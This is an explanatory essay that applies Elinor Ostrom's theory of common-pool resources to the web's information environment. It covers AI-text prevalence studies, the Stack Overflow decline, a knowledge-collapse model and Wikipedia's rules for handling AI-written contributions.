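# Governing a shared information environment full of AI content as a commons

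## Common-pool resources and Ostrom's eight design principles

The information environment is the shared body of text, images, sound and video, along with signals of its reliability, that people use to form beliefs. Governing it as a commons means treating it somewhat like a fishery or a pasture. Many people draw on it, careless use can spoil it, and its users may be able to protect it through rules they make and enforce themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draw on this environment and add to it on a large scale, which gives an older theory of the commons a new application. That theory owes most to the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on how communities manage shared resources. Ostrom studied irrigation canals, fishing grounds, forests and groundwater, and the theory is easiest to understand through these cases.

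### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all, on which each herdsman keeps as many cattle as possible. War, poaching and disease may limit the herds for centuries. Once those checks fall away, each herdsman has reason to add another animal, because he receives its full value while all the herds share the effects of overgrazing. Suppose there are n equal herdsmen, and an extra animal is worth G to its owner and does damage D to the pasture. The owner gains whenever G is greater than D/n, but the group loses whenever D is greater than G. With ten herdsmen, an owner can gain by adding an animal that does damage worth nine times its value. Since every herdsman reasons this way, together they destroy the pasture.

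Hardin's reasoning was not new. According to the encyclopedia entry on Econlib, an online economics library, the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked in 1832 why cattle on English commons were so puny and the land so bare, and gave much the same answer. But Hardin's version caught on, and many readers concluded that either the resource should be divided among private owners or a government should impose rules from outside.

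Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, disputed how widely Hardin's logic applies more than the logic itself. A pasture that anyone may use in any way is a case of open access, a shared resource with no rules about who may use it or how. But many real pastures, canals and fishing grounds are used by a known group under its own rules, some of them centuries old. The mathematical models that economists used to support Hardin, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, also wrongly leave out people's ability to make rules together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, police keep two suspects in separate cells so that they cannot agree on a story, whereas herders on a pasture can talk to each other and change the rules they are under.

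Part of the muddle came from the phrase "common property", which runs together a kind of resource and a kind of ownership. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, the Nobel lecture, separates them by sorting goods on two properties. One is how hard it is to keep people from using the good. The other is subtractability, the degree to which one person's use reduces what is left for others. Both run from low to high, and the four corners look like this:

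| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep users out | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: a weather forecast |
| Easy to keep users out | Private good: food | Toll good: a theatre |

A common-pool resource may belong to a state, a company, a village or nobody. The problem of governing it comes from the nature of the resource, and ownership is one part of the solution. Ostrom and the political scientist Edella Schlager divided ownership into five rights that a user might hold: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell or lease any of these. Fishers who cannot sell or lease their fishing ground may still hold the other four.

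Whoever owns a common-pool resource, its users have to manage both appropriation and provision, and they can fail at either. Appropriation is taking from the resource, as when a farmer lets water onto a field, and provision is maintaining it, as when farmers clear the canal.

### Eight principles and a Spanish water court

Ostrom first hoped to find the particular rules that make for success. Ostrom's team at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies and recorded a common set of variables for 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. The variety defeated the plan. The team counted 27 different boundary rules, which in these cases settled who could use the resource (by place of residence, for instance, or membership of an organisation), and 112 different rules on when, where and how to harvest. A rule that went with success in one place went with failure in another.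 So Ostrom moved up a level and asked what the long-lived systems had in common that the failed ones lacked. The result was eight design principles. (The name misled many readers, and Ostrom later thought that "best practices" might have served better, since few of the fishers and farmers had any such list in mind.) In plain words:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
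2. The rules on taking suit local conditions, and what users get is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch both the users and the state of the resource, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to users.
5. Sanctions are graduated: a first or minor breach brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious breaches bring larger ones.
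6. Users have a quick, cheap, local way to settle disputes.
7. The government does not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance works in layers, with small groups inside larger ones.

The irrigated plain around Valencia, in eastern Spain, is one of the cases in *Governing the Commons*. Farmers there take water from the river Turia through a set of canals, and the farmers along each canal form a community. A right to water goes with a plot of land inside the irrigated area, so it is clear who may use the water. When water is scarce, the farmers take turns in order along the canal, and a farmer who is not ready when the water arrives waits for the next round. Much of the monitoring then takes no extra effort, because the next farmer in line is already there and has good reason to notice a neighbour who takes too long. The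 communities also employ guards. In a severe drought, the crops at greatest risk get water first, regardless of their place in the order. Fines depend on how serious the offence is and have usually been low.

Disputes go to the Water Court, made up of the trustees who head eight irrigation communities. Cultural Valencia's *Water Court. UNESCO World Heritage Site* explains that the members of each community elect their trustee, who must own land and farm it in person. Spain.info's *Irrigation tribunals in the Spanish Mediterranean* notes that the court sits every Thursday at midday at a door of Valencia's cathedral. It hears cases orally. Tradition dates the court to the tenth century, under Muslim rule, and according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, it has been an official part of the Spanish legal system since 1978. So a farmer belongs to a canal community, the community sends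 a trustee to the court, and the state lets the court's judgments stand.

The history of this case is less settled than the book suggests. The economic historian Samuel Garrido points out that Ostrom's information on the Valencian communities came from works that present them as democratic. Other research describes the boards that ran the canals in the eighteenth century as elected but oligarchic. Valencia is therefore good evidence for clear boundaries, easy monitoring and a local court, but weaker evidence that the system lasted because ordinary farmers wrote the rules.

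### Talk, fines and self-chosen fines

Field cases cannot isolate the effect of any one rule, because other conditions vary at the same time. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) studied the problem in the laboratory instead. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who held that promises without a sword behind them are only words.

Eight players each received an endowment of tokens in every round and split it between two markets. One paid a fixed return per token. The other worked as a common-pool resource: its total yield depended on how many tokens the whole group put in, and players shared that yield in proportion to their tokens. If player *i* has *e* tokens and puts *x* of them into the shared market, the payoff is

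*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*) · *F*(*X*)

where *w* is the fixed return, *X* is the group's total in the shared market and *F*(*X*) is what that market yields. Game theory predicts that each player will put in 8 tokens, 64 in all. The group would earn most with a total of 36.

To see where the gap comes from, suppose a token earns 5 cents in the safe market and the shared market yields 23*X* − *X*²/4 cents, which gives exactly those two totals. When the group has 36 tokens in the shared market, the average player has 4.5 there. A player who adds one more earns about 12.6 cents from it, far more than the 5 cents it would earn in the safe market. But the extra token costs the other seven players about 7.9 cents, so the group gains only 4.75 cents, less than if the token had stayed in the safe market. The player gains at the others' expense, like Hardin's herder adding a cow. At 36 tokens the shared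 market earns 324 cents more than the same tokens would have earned in the safe market, but at 64 the surplus falls to 128 cents.

At first, players who could not communicate did even worse than predicted and put in more than 64. The experimenters then changed one thing at a time. Some groups could talk face to face between rounds, but nobody could enforce a promise, and players saw only the group's total, not each other's choices. These groups agreed on a target, mostly kept to it, scolded the unknown culprit when the total was high, and earned much more, although in theory such talk should change nothing. Other groups could not talk but could pay a fee to fine another player. They did this far more often than theory predicts, mostly to people who overused the shared market, though a few players seem to have fined others in revenge. Gross earnings rose, but by less than the total of the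 fees and fines. Groups that could talk and then decide whether to have fines did best. Those that adopted their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the best possible return, after subtracting the few fines they needed.

The pattern looks similar outside the university. Ostrom's lecture describes an experiment by Juan Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues in ten Colombian villages whose people depend on local forests. Villagers chose how much time to spend harvesting. In five villages, the players could talk to each other. In the other five, the experimenters imposed a rule that set harvesting at the best level for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a penalty for going over. Villagers under the imposed rule harvested more than those who had talked. Communication also worked better than penalties in a computer game in which players steered figures around a screen to collect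 tokens, a study that Ostrom and others published in *Science* (reported in *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*, 2010).

These are strong results for small groups whose members can meet. But Ostrom found that the pessimistic prediction roughly holds when people do not know one another and cannot communicate.

### What 91 studies found

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of Ostrom's principles) to 5 (highly supportive). Two people scored each study, and the lower score was used when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Detailed case studies supported the principles more (3.85 on average) than the nine purely theoretical papers did (2.33).

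The more telling part of the review covers 77 individual cases. For each one, the reviewers recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. Many case reports don't cover some of the principles, so the totals differ from row to row. The last column gives the ratio of cases that fit the theory (success with the principle, or failure without it) to cases that don't.

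| Principle | Present among successes | Present among failures | Fitting cases per misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries: users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| 1. Clear boundaries: resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to costs | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| 3. Users can change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
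| 4. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| 6. Local dispute settlement | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every row shows a positive link with success, and only the link for nested layers misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The links vary widely in strength, however. Having monitors helps, but having monitors who answer to the users distinguishes success from failure much more sharply. In one of the reviewers' examples, from Nepal, villagers in one forest hired and paid their own guards and could supervise them. In a second forest, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no such control over them, and people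 were cutting too much timber by the end of the study. Graduated sanctions, which get a good deal of attention in writing about the commons, have one of the weaker links with success.

These counts have limitations. The three reviewers all worked at Ostrom's university and relied on what each case's author reported, and the literature includes only cases that somebody found worth writing up. The counts also show only an association, and cause may run the other way. One study of 95 Indian forests found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is in trouble.

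The principles do not guarantee success. Of the 20 failed cases with relevant information, 13 had a recognised right to organise. Cox and colleagues recommend reading the principles as probabilistic, and they accept the criticism that the list is incomplete. For instance, it omits outside markets, which can make people depend less on the resource and so care less about it. Some critics think successful governance depends mainly on trust, and that the formal rules merely follow from it. Others find the first principle, clearly defined boundaries, too rigid because herders in the Sahel manage overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go.

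The main doubt about applying the principles to the information environment is its scale. Ostrom drew them from small, mostly local systems, and the reviewers say they did not test the principles on larger ones. They think it plausible that proportional costs, participation, dispute settlement and nested layers would carry over to higher levels of government, but this is an informed guess.

### From pastures to knowledge

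Ostrom and the librarian Charlotte Hess argued in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007) that the analysis of common-pool resources also applies to knowledge, although Ostrom's own table lists knowledge as a public good and readers can copy information without loss to anyone else. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises the reasoning. Ideas do not wear out, but people have to store them, sort them, pass them on, check them and keep track of where they came from. The systems they use can become congested, and the people themselves have limited time. System capacity and people's time are therefore subtractable, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others.

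*Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (Linåker and Runeson, 2022) reaches a similar view from three projects in which organisations share data, one each on roads, alarms at a research facility and Swedish job advertisements. A fishery has to limit use, but a shared dataset benefits from having more users. The labour of maintaining it is scarce, so the projects' rules mostly encourage people to contribute. Ostrom's framework still applies, though provision matters more than appropriation. A community also has to decide for itself what a body of knowledge includes, whereas a lake's boundary is its shore. Critics dispute how far the comparison with natural resources can go.

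AI affects both what people take from such a commons and what they put into it. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Training data is the text and media an AI model learns from. AI-generated content is text, images, sound or video that generative AI has produced wholly or mostly by itself.

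## What AI content uses up in the information environment

The first objection to treating information as a commons, suggested by Ostrom's own table, is that copying a text leaves it intact. This is true of the text itself. Even *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) runs into this objection, because it defines a commons as a resource that use depletes and a page later describes digital goods as "non-rivalrous", meaning that use does not deplete them.

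To learn from a text, people need time to read it, someone to check whether it is true, and signs of which texts to trust. The supply of texts also depends on people who are willing to write in public. All of these can be depleted, and AI-generated content affects them in different ways.

| What runs down | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' attention | Yes. Nobody can spend the same hour twice | Overuse |
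| The labour of checking | Yes. A volunteer who checks one item leaves another unchecked | Overuse |
| The reliability of signals | Honest use leaves them as they were. Deceptive use weakens them for everyone | Pollution |
| Willingness to contribute | No. It falls when the rewards for contributing dry up | Too little provision |

### Epistemic commons and epistemic pollution

The idea is older than chatbots, and two philosophers supplied much of its vocabulary. In *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* (2021), Hrishikesh Joshi uses the term "epistemic commons" for the stock of evidence and ideas that a society shares ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). Joshi worries that people who hold evidence for an unpopular view keep quiet to save themselves trouble, which leaves everyone else reasoning from a lopsided body of evidence. Each silence does little damage, most of it to other people, so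 the incentives resemble those of Hardin's herders.

Nobody can check most of what they believe, so people sensibly rely on cues such as a speaker's credentials or the look of a scientific journal. In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), Neil Levy worries about people faking these cues, as predatory journals do when they imitate peer-reviewed ones, and calls this "epistemic pollution." On his view, many people with false beliefs are reasoning well in a bad environment.

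Huang and Siddarth, of the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project, applied the commons idea to generative AI a few months after the release of ChatGPT. They argued that AI developers take from the commons and put material of unknown quality back into it much faster than people can. They expected cheap low-quality text to spread, content to become more uniform, and people to contribute less. They also worried about later AI models, and compared the web to the atmosphere after nuclear tests, which upset radiocarbon dating for everything that came later. They admitted that nobody had yet studied any of this in depth, though researchers have since studied some of it.

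### Why posting pays

Hardin's calculation for grazing also applies to posting. Suppose a poster earns 1 from an item, in advertising money for instance, and readers lose time worth 5 working out whether to believe it. If 1,000 users, including the poster, share that loss evenly, the poster loses 5/1,000 = 0.005 and comes out 0.995 ahead, while the group as a whole loses a net 4. If all 1,000 users post one such item, each earns 1, loses 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, and ends up 4 worse off.

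The same calculation explains junk mail, so generative AI did not create the problem. It reduced the work of making each item, which the calculation above leaves out. If an item takes 2 units of work to write, a poster who will earn 1 from it does not bother. If a model writes it for 0.01, the poster gains 0.985. The effort of writing used to limit the number of items without anyone having to make a rule, as war, poaching and disease limited numbers on Hardin's pasture.

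A shared pasture is in one respect an easier case than the information environment. An extra cow does a fixed amount of damage, so each herder's share shrinks as the group grows. But each reader has to check an item separately, so the total burden of checking grows with the audience. If that burden is 0.005 per reader, an item that reaches a million people imposes a total burden of 5,000, while the poster still bears only 0.005.

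The group can also gain from AI content. If each of the 1,000 readers gets 0.01 worth of use out of the item, the group gains 6 (1 + 10 − 5). If better tools cut the effort of checking from 5 to 0.5, the group would gain 0.5 even from an item that is useless to its readers. So the harm depends on how useful the items are and how much effort they take to check. A count of AI-written pages measures neither, though it is what researchers have measured best.

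### How much of the web AI has written

The most careful estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran the pages through AI detectors, which are programs that guess from style or statistics whether AI wrote a text. Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the team estimated the mistakes and corrected for them. In its simplest form, such a correction is

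true share = (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

where *f* is the share of pages that the detector flags, *a* is the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake, and *c* is the share of AI-written pages that it catches. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. To find the false alarms, they looked at pages from before 2022, when the web held almost no AI text. Their main detector flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages from that period and 28.5 percent of the pages that mixed English with another language. To find the misses, they used collections of known AI text. The detector caught about 72 percent of the fully AI-generated texts in English and only 36 percent of those in other languages.

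After correction, about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95 percent interval 22.9 to 24.4). Among English-only pages, the share was about 33 percent. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

That figure for English is hard to reconcile with one from the Pew Research Center. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot. The researchers used the same main detector but did not correct for its errors. Pew reports that it flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also missed 28 percent of AI text, the formula above raises Pew's figure only to about 13 percent.

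Differences in what the teams counted may explain part of the remaining gap. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about two in five of the archived pages, whereas Pew scored the whole body text. Visokay and colleagues also seem to have used a lower threshold for flagging pages, since they flagged more of the old English ones. The rise is clear in both studies, but the level is much less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

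Among newly published pages, the shares are higher:

- Pew found signs of AI in 35 percent of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date at all.
- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that AI had written or helped to write roughly 35 percent of new English-language websites by mid-2025. They drew their sample from the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages.
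- The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles. According to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, AI wrote most of the text in 49.9 percent of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026. The firm averaged three detectors. Each gave false alarms on fewer than 2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, fewer than 2 percent of test articles that AI models had written from short summaries. Graphite did not test articles that a person had edited afterwards.

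Graphite's estimate of the AI share among articles has stayed near one half since early 2025, while the share among all pages has risen faster than before. Both can be true if the growth now comes mainly from pages that are not articles. Visokay and colleagues found that 79 percent of the increase since late 2021 came from the sites with the weakest links to the rest of the web, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and private people. By contrast, they cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found AI use in about 9 percent.

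All these figures are far below a well-known forecast. In 2022, Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). But the studies cover only text, and Common Crawl misses many of the big social platforms, so its snapshots provide little data on social media posts.

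### Who pays in time

AI text appears on a quarter of web pages but seems to take up a smaller share of people's attention. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In the top group, a few hundred sites that include Wikimedia's and the Internet Archive, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 27.5 percent in the bottom group. Over the whole period, the top group held only about 4 percent of the pages, but a person who clicked links at random would have spent 30 percent of their time there. Graphite also reports that mostly AI-written articles rarely appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, and suspects that this is why their share stopped growing. Random clicking is only a rough approximation of real reading, and Graphite is not a neutral source because it sells advice on search rankings. Still, both findings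 suggest that search engines and links keep readers from seeing much of the AI text online.

A search engine can rank a bad page so low that nobody sees it, but the editors of a shared encyclopedia or archive have to look at whatever arrives. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, point out that AI content often looks careful even when its facts or sources are wrong, so spotting it takes time. They think the burden is heaviest for small communities, such as the editors of encyclopedias in minority languages, who have little time to check facts.

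Small communities had too few people to check content even before chatbots. Huang and Siddarth mention the Scots Wikipedia, where some of the content was plainly wrong, and the Swedish and Cebuano editions, where bots had written most of the articles. Researchers trained AI models on this material, assuming Wikipedia was good human writing. In such cases, the shortage of checkers harms people far outside the community.

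### Fluent prose and photographs as evidence

Signals wear out in a different way, because one person's reading of a signal doesn't leave less of it for others. Suppose that 90 percent of careful reports read fluently and only 10 percent of careless ones do. If half of all reports are careful, a reader who meets a fluent report can be 90 percent sure that it is careful. Now suppose that chatbots let 90 percent of careless authors write fluently too. The reader can then be only 50 percent sure, the same as without looking at the prose. Fluency no longer helps readers tell careful reports from careless ones, even though no text has changed or disappeared. Careful authors lose as well, because writing fluently no longer gives readers a reason to trust them.

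Hardin described pollution as the reverse of the pasture problem, because people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. His description also fits the effect of AI content on fluent prose as a signal of care. Careful authors can write fluently indefinitely without weakening that signal, and only people who use fluent prose to imitate care damage it.

A recent case shows how this affects writers. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its latest winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the matter was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described the case. Ten years earlier, a well-made story would have been enough evidence that someone had worked hard on it.

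Dolezal and colleagues provide the best evidence against a simpler worry, that AI is filling the web with falsehoods. They sampled new websites each month from 2022 to May 2025 and found that the estimated rate of false statements did not rise with the amount of AI text, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed that AI was bringing them more false information. The test could easily miss a small effect, since it compares only 33 months. AI websites were more alike, with pairs scoring 33 percent higher on average for similarity of meaning than pairs of other sites. They were also much more cheerful in tone.

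Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the danger may be a loss of trust in the web as a whole. If people can't tell human from AI writing, they may discount everything, and dishonest people can exploit the doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend"). The researchers expect images to have a worse effect, because people have long treated a photograph as proof that something happened. This is conjecture, since they measured text and did not measure changes in trust.

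### Fewer questions in public

An answer posted on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, stays up for every programmer who later meets the same problem, while a chatbot's answer usually stays in a private window. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the site also loses a visit, and with it the chance that the visitor will vote, say thanks or answer somebody else's question. Huang and Siddarth use an existing term for this, the "paradox of reuse", in which people who get a source's contents through an AI system stop visiting the source and so stop adding to it. In Ostrom's terms it is a failure of provision, because people keep using the shared resource but stop helping to maintain it.

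Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues (2024) measured ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow. To separate it from everything else that changed after November 2022, they compared the site with similar ones in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25 percent relative to those sites, as Noroozian and colleagues report.

Later work confirms the fall but makes it look less like a general loss of knowledge. According to a summary in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages and among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) follows the site's questions from 2020 to 2025. The decline in easy questions occurred almost entirely in topics where Stack Overflow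 already had a lot of material for AI models to learn from. The number of difficult questions rose whether or not the topic had much material. Burtch and colleagues (2024) found fewer questions on Stack Overflow but no effect on the general discussion site Reddit, according to *Beyond Code* (2025).

Many of the questions that disappeared were probably repeats. Another person asking how to sort a list adds nothing to the commons, and a chatbot that answers them saves volunteers' time. The fall in newer users is more worrying, because some of today's beginners would have been answering the difficult questions in ten years. It is also unclear what will happen with new software, for which no old answers exist.

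*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) raises another doubt, because the reasoning that used to happen on Stack Overflow may have moved to company wikis and private chats, and data from one platform can't show whether knowledge has shrunk or only moved out of sight. For the public, the effect is much the same as long as the new places stay closed. The pattern also extends beyond programmers. A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, cited in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for it.

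### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and two colleagues at MIT model where this could lead in the long run. In their model, a good decision needs both general and specific knowledge. A doctor has to know how diseases work, which is general, and what is wrong with this particular patient, which is specific. The specific knowledge is worth nothing without the general. When doctors work hard on a case, they learn about the patient and also add a little to what the profession knows. They benefit from learning about the patient but get almost none of the benefit of adding to the profession's knowledge, so they have no reason to take that contribution into account. When an AI adviser offers good specific advice for free, doctors sensibly work less hard and so add less to the profession's general knowledge.

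The stock of general knowledge, *X*, measures how precisely the community understands a world that keeps changing. In each period it follows the rule

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *S*) + *d*

where *X*′ is the stock in the next period, *S* is what everyone's effort adds to it, and *d* is how far the world moves in the meantime. Because the world moves, old knowledge loses value, and the community has to keep learning merely to stand still. With *d* = 0.1, for example, a stock of 5 needs additions of 5 in every period: 5 + 5 makes 10, and 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If the additions fall to 2.5 and stay there, the stock sinks to about 3.9. In the model, they don't stay there. The less general knowledge there is, the less a doctor gains from studying the patient, so effort drops again.

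Whether this spiral ends depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists measure as an elasticity. The critical value in this model is 4, at which a 10 percent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. When the stock of knowledge is already small, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people actually make only halves, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort drops to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

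Below an elasticity of 4, general knowledge survives, although more accurate AI still leaves less of it. Above 4, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community ends at zero, however much it knew at the start. In both cases, people are best served by AI that is less accurate than it could be, because advice discourages more than it helps once it becomes very good.

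*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) mentions two other models that raise related concerns. Peterson (2024) argues that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. In the model by Baumann and colleagues (2026), generative AI becomes less useful as more people rely on it, so people can end up worse off than before AI.

The critics of Acemoglu and colleagues mostly attack the assumptions. Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured the elasticity, and it surely differs between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training keeps doctors' effort from falling very far. Their basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. In an extension, AI systems produce knowledge that only partly replaces what people find out. The trap remains, but some knowledge survives in it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model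 consists of identical people who never overlap with the next, so no older person is around to teach. Kallel and El Louadi argue that people who save effort on one task may spend it on harder problems, and so add to the commons elsewhere. The rise in difficult questions on Stack Overflow fits that idea, though one website is weak evidence. The model therefore shows how a collapse could happen but does not estimate how likely one is.

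The remedies are also disputed. The MIT Stone Center, which published the model, concludes that governments would need to impose a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (systems that give advice or act for a particular user) until public knowledge recovers, and then permanently cap its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically impossible and prefer better ways of pooling what people learn. Better pooling always helps in the model too, but it matters who does the pooling. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, which presents a companion model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve what a community learns. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

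## Boundary rules on contributions: Wikipedia, arXiv and open-source projects

Some communities have responded to AI content without waiting for a government, by setting their own rules on what people may add to a shared resource. These are boundary rules in Ostrom's sense, but they limit contributions, whereas the rules on Valencia's canals limit who may take water. Anyone may read and copy Wikipedia, so its boundary rules govern who may write and what they may write.

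Scholars were applying Ostrom's first principle, on boundaries, to contributors long before chatbots. Viégas and colleagues applied her design principles to Wikipedia in 2007, as did Forte, Larco and Bruckman in 2009. Linåker and Runeson report that Forte and colleagues defined the boundary as who has the right to contribute. They thought it especially important on a site where people can join in without knowing how the work is done. They also found that Wikipedia's governance rested on social norms that editors had developed over the years.

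One of those norms is that editors put effort into what they add so that others don't have to clean up after them. Wikipedia's information page on large language models (the models behind chatbots) describes this as an informal social contract. The contract worked partly because writing a passable encyclopedia article used to be hard.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

In 2023, editors of the English Wikipedia considered banning AI text but thought a ban would be too harsh. Two years later, one reviewer of new articles complained of a non-stop flood of "horrendous drafts". In August 2025, the editors allowed administrators, volunteers who can delete pages, to remove some AI-written articles without the usual discussion. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that Wikipedia has to be able to delete bogus articles as quickly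 as people can produce them.

Wikipedia then adopted a short guideline against generating whole new articles with AI. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw it as a placeholder. They replaced it in March 2026 after a discussion among more than 40 people, most of whom strongly supported the change. By then, AI cases were taking up more and more of the administrators' time, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

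Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bars editors from using a model to generate or rewrite article text. They may ask one to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some after checking them, provided the model adds no content of its own. A separate guideline lets editors use AI for translation, with conditions.

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. Editors of the German edition voted 208 to 108 in February 2026 for a stricter ban that also covers text a model has only edited. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* notes that editors there may permanently block repeat offenders.

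### From a stock phrase to a deleted page

Software screens contributions to Wikipedia first, and volunteers do the rest of the screening. Since September 2026, the visual editor has warned anyone who pastes in text that still carries a chatbot's hidden metadata. A filter also logs edits that look AI-written. Some volunteers have worked together since 2023 in WikiProject AI Cleanup, which focuses on unsourced and badly written AI text.

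According to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, a volunteer can begin by searching the encyclopedia for phrases that chatbots overuse, such as "stands as a testament". People use these phrases too, so searching for several at once works better. The volunteer then looks through the article's history for the edit that added the passage. If it was added before 2023, a human almost certainly wrote it, and the guide warns that this happens "startlingly often".

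Next, the volunteer opens the sources. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, retells an example from the project's page. An entry on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, contained AI-written paragraphs that cited a German and a French work. Both works exist, but neither was relevant, and the French one was about a different species. A volunteer who finds something like this also checks the contributor's other recent additions and asks them about it. Cases too big for one volunteer go to a public noticeboard.

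The outcome depends on how much of the article the volunteer can save. If a reference does not exist, the volunteer removes it along with the claim it was meant to support. If the subject is worthwhile, the volunteer may cut the article to a few sound sentences, or return it to the drafts area if it is less than 90 days old. Otherwise the volunteer proposes deletion, and if anyone objects, the editors discuss it, usually for about a week.

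Speedy deletion skips the discussion, but administrators can use it only when the page itself shows that nobody checked it. Typical evidence is a reference that cannot exist, or a leftover line such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". A high score from an AI detector is not enough. The information page describes speedy deletion of AI articles as exceptional. People who add such text get warnings in four levels, much like Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

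In one study, people who use chatbots a lot could tell whether an article was AI-written about 90 percent of the time, while people who rarely use them did little better than chance. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages as AI-written has probably accused one editor falsely. That is right only if about half the pages the expert checks are AI-written. In August 2024, detectors flagged roughly 5 in 100 new English articles. If that is the share of AI-written pages, an expert who is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds will tag 4.5 of the 5 AI-written pages and 9.5 of the 95 human-written ones, so about two in three accusations will be false. Searching for stock phrases and discarding older text first helps considerably, because AI text is much more common in the pages that remain.

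### What checkers find in the flagged articles

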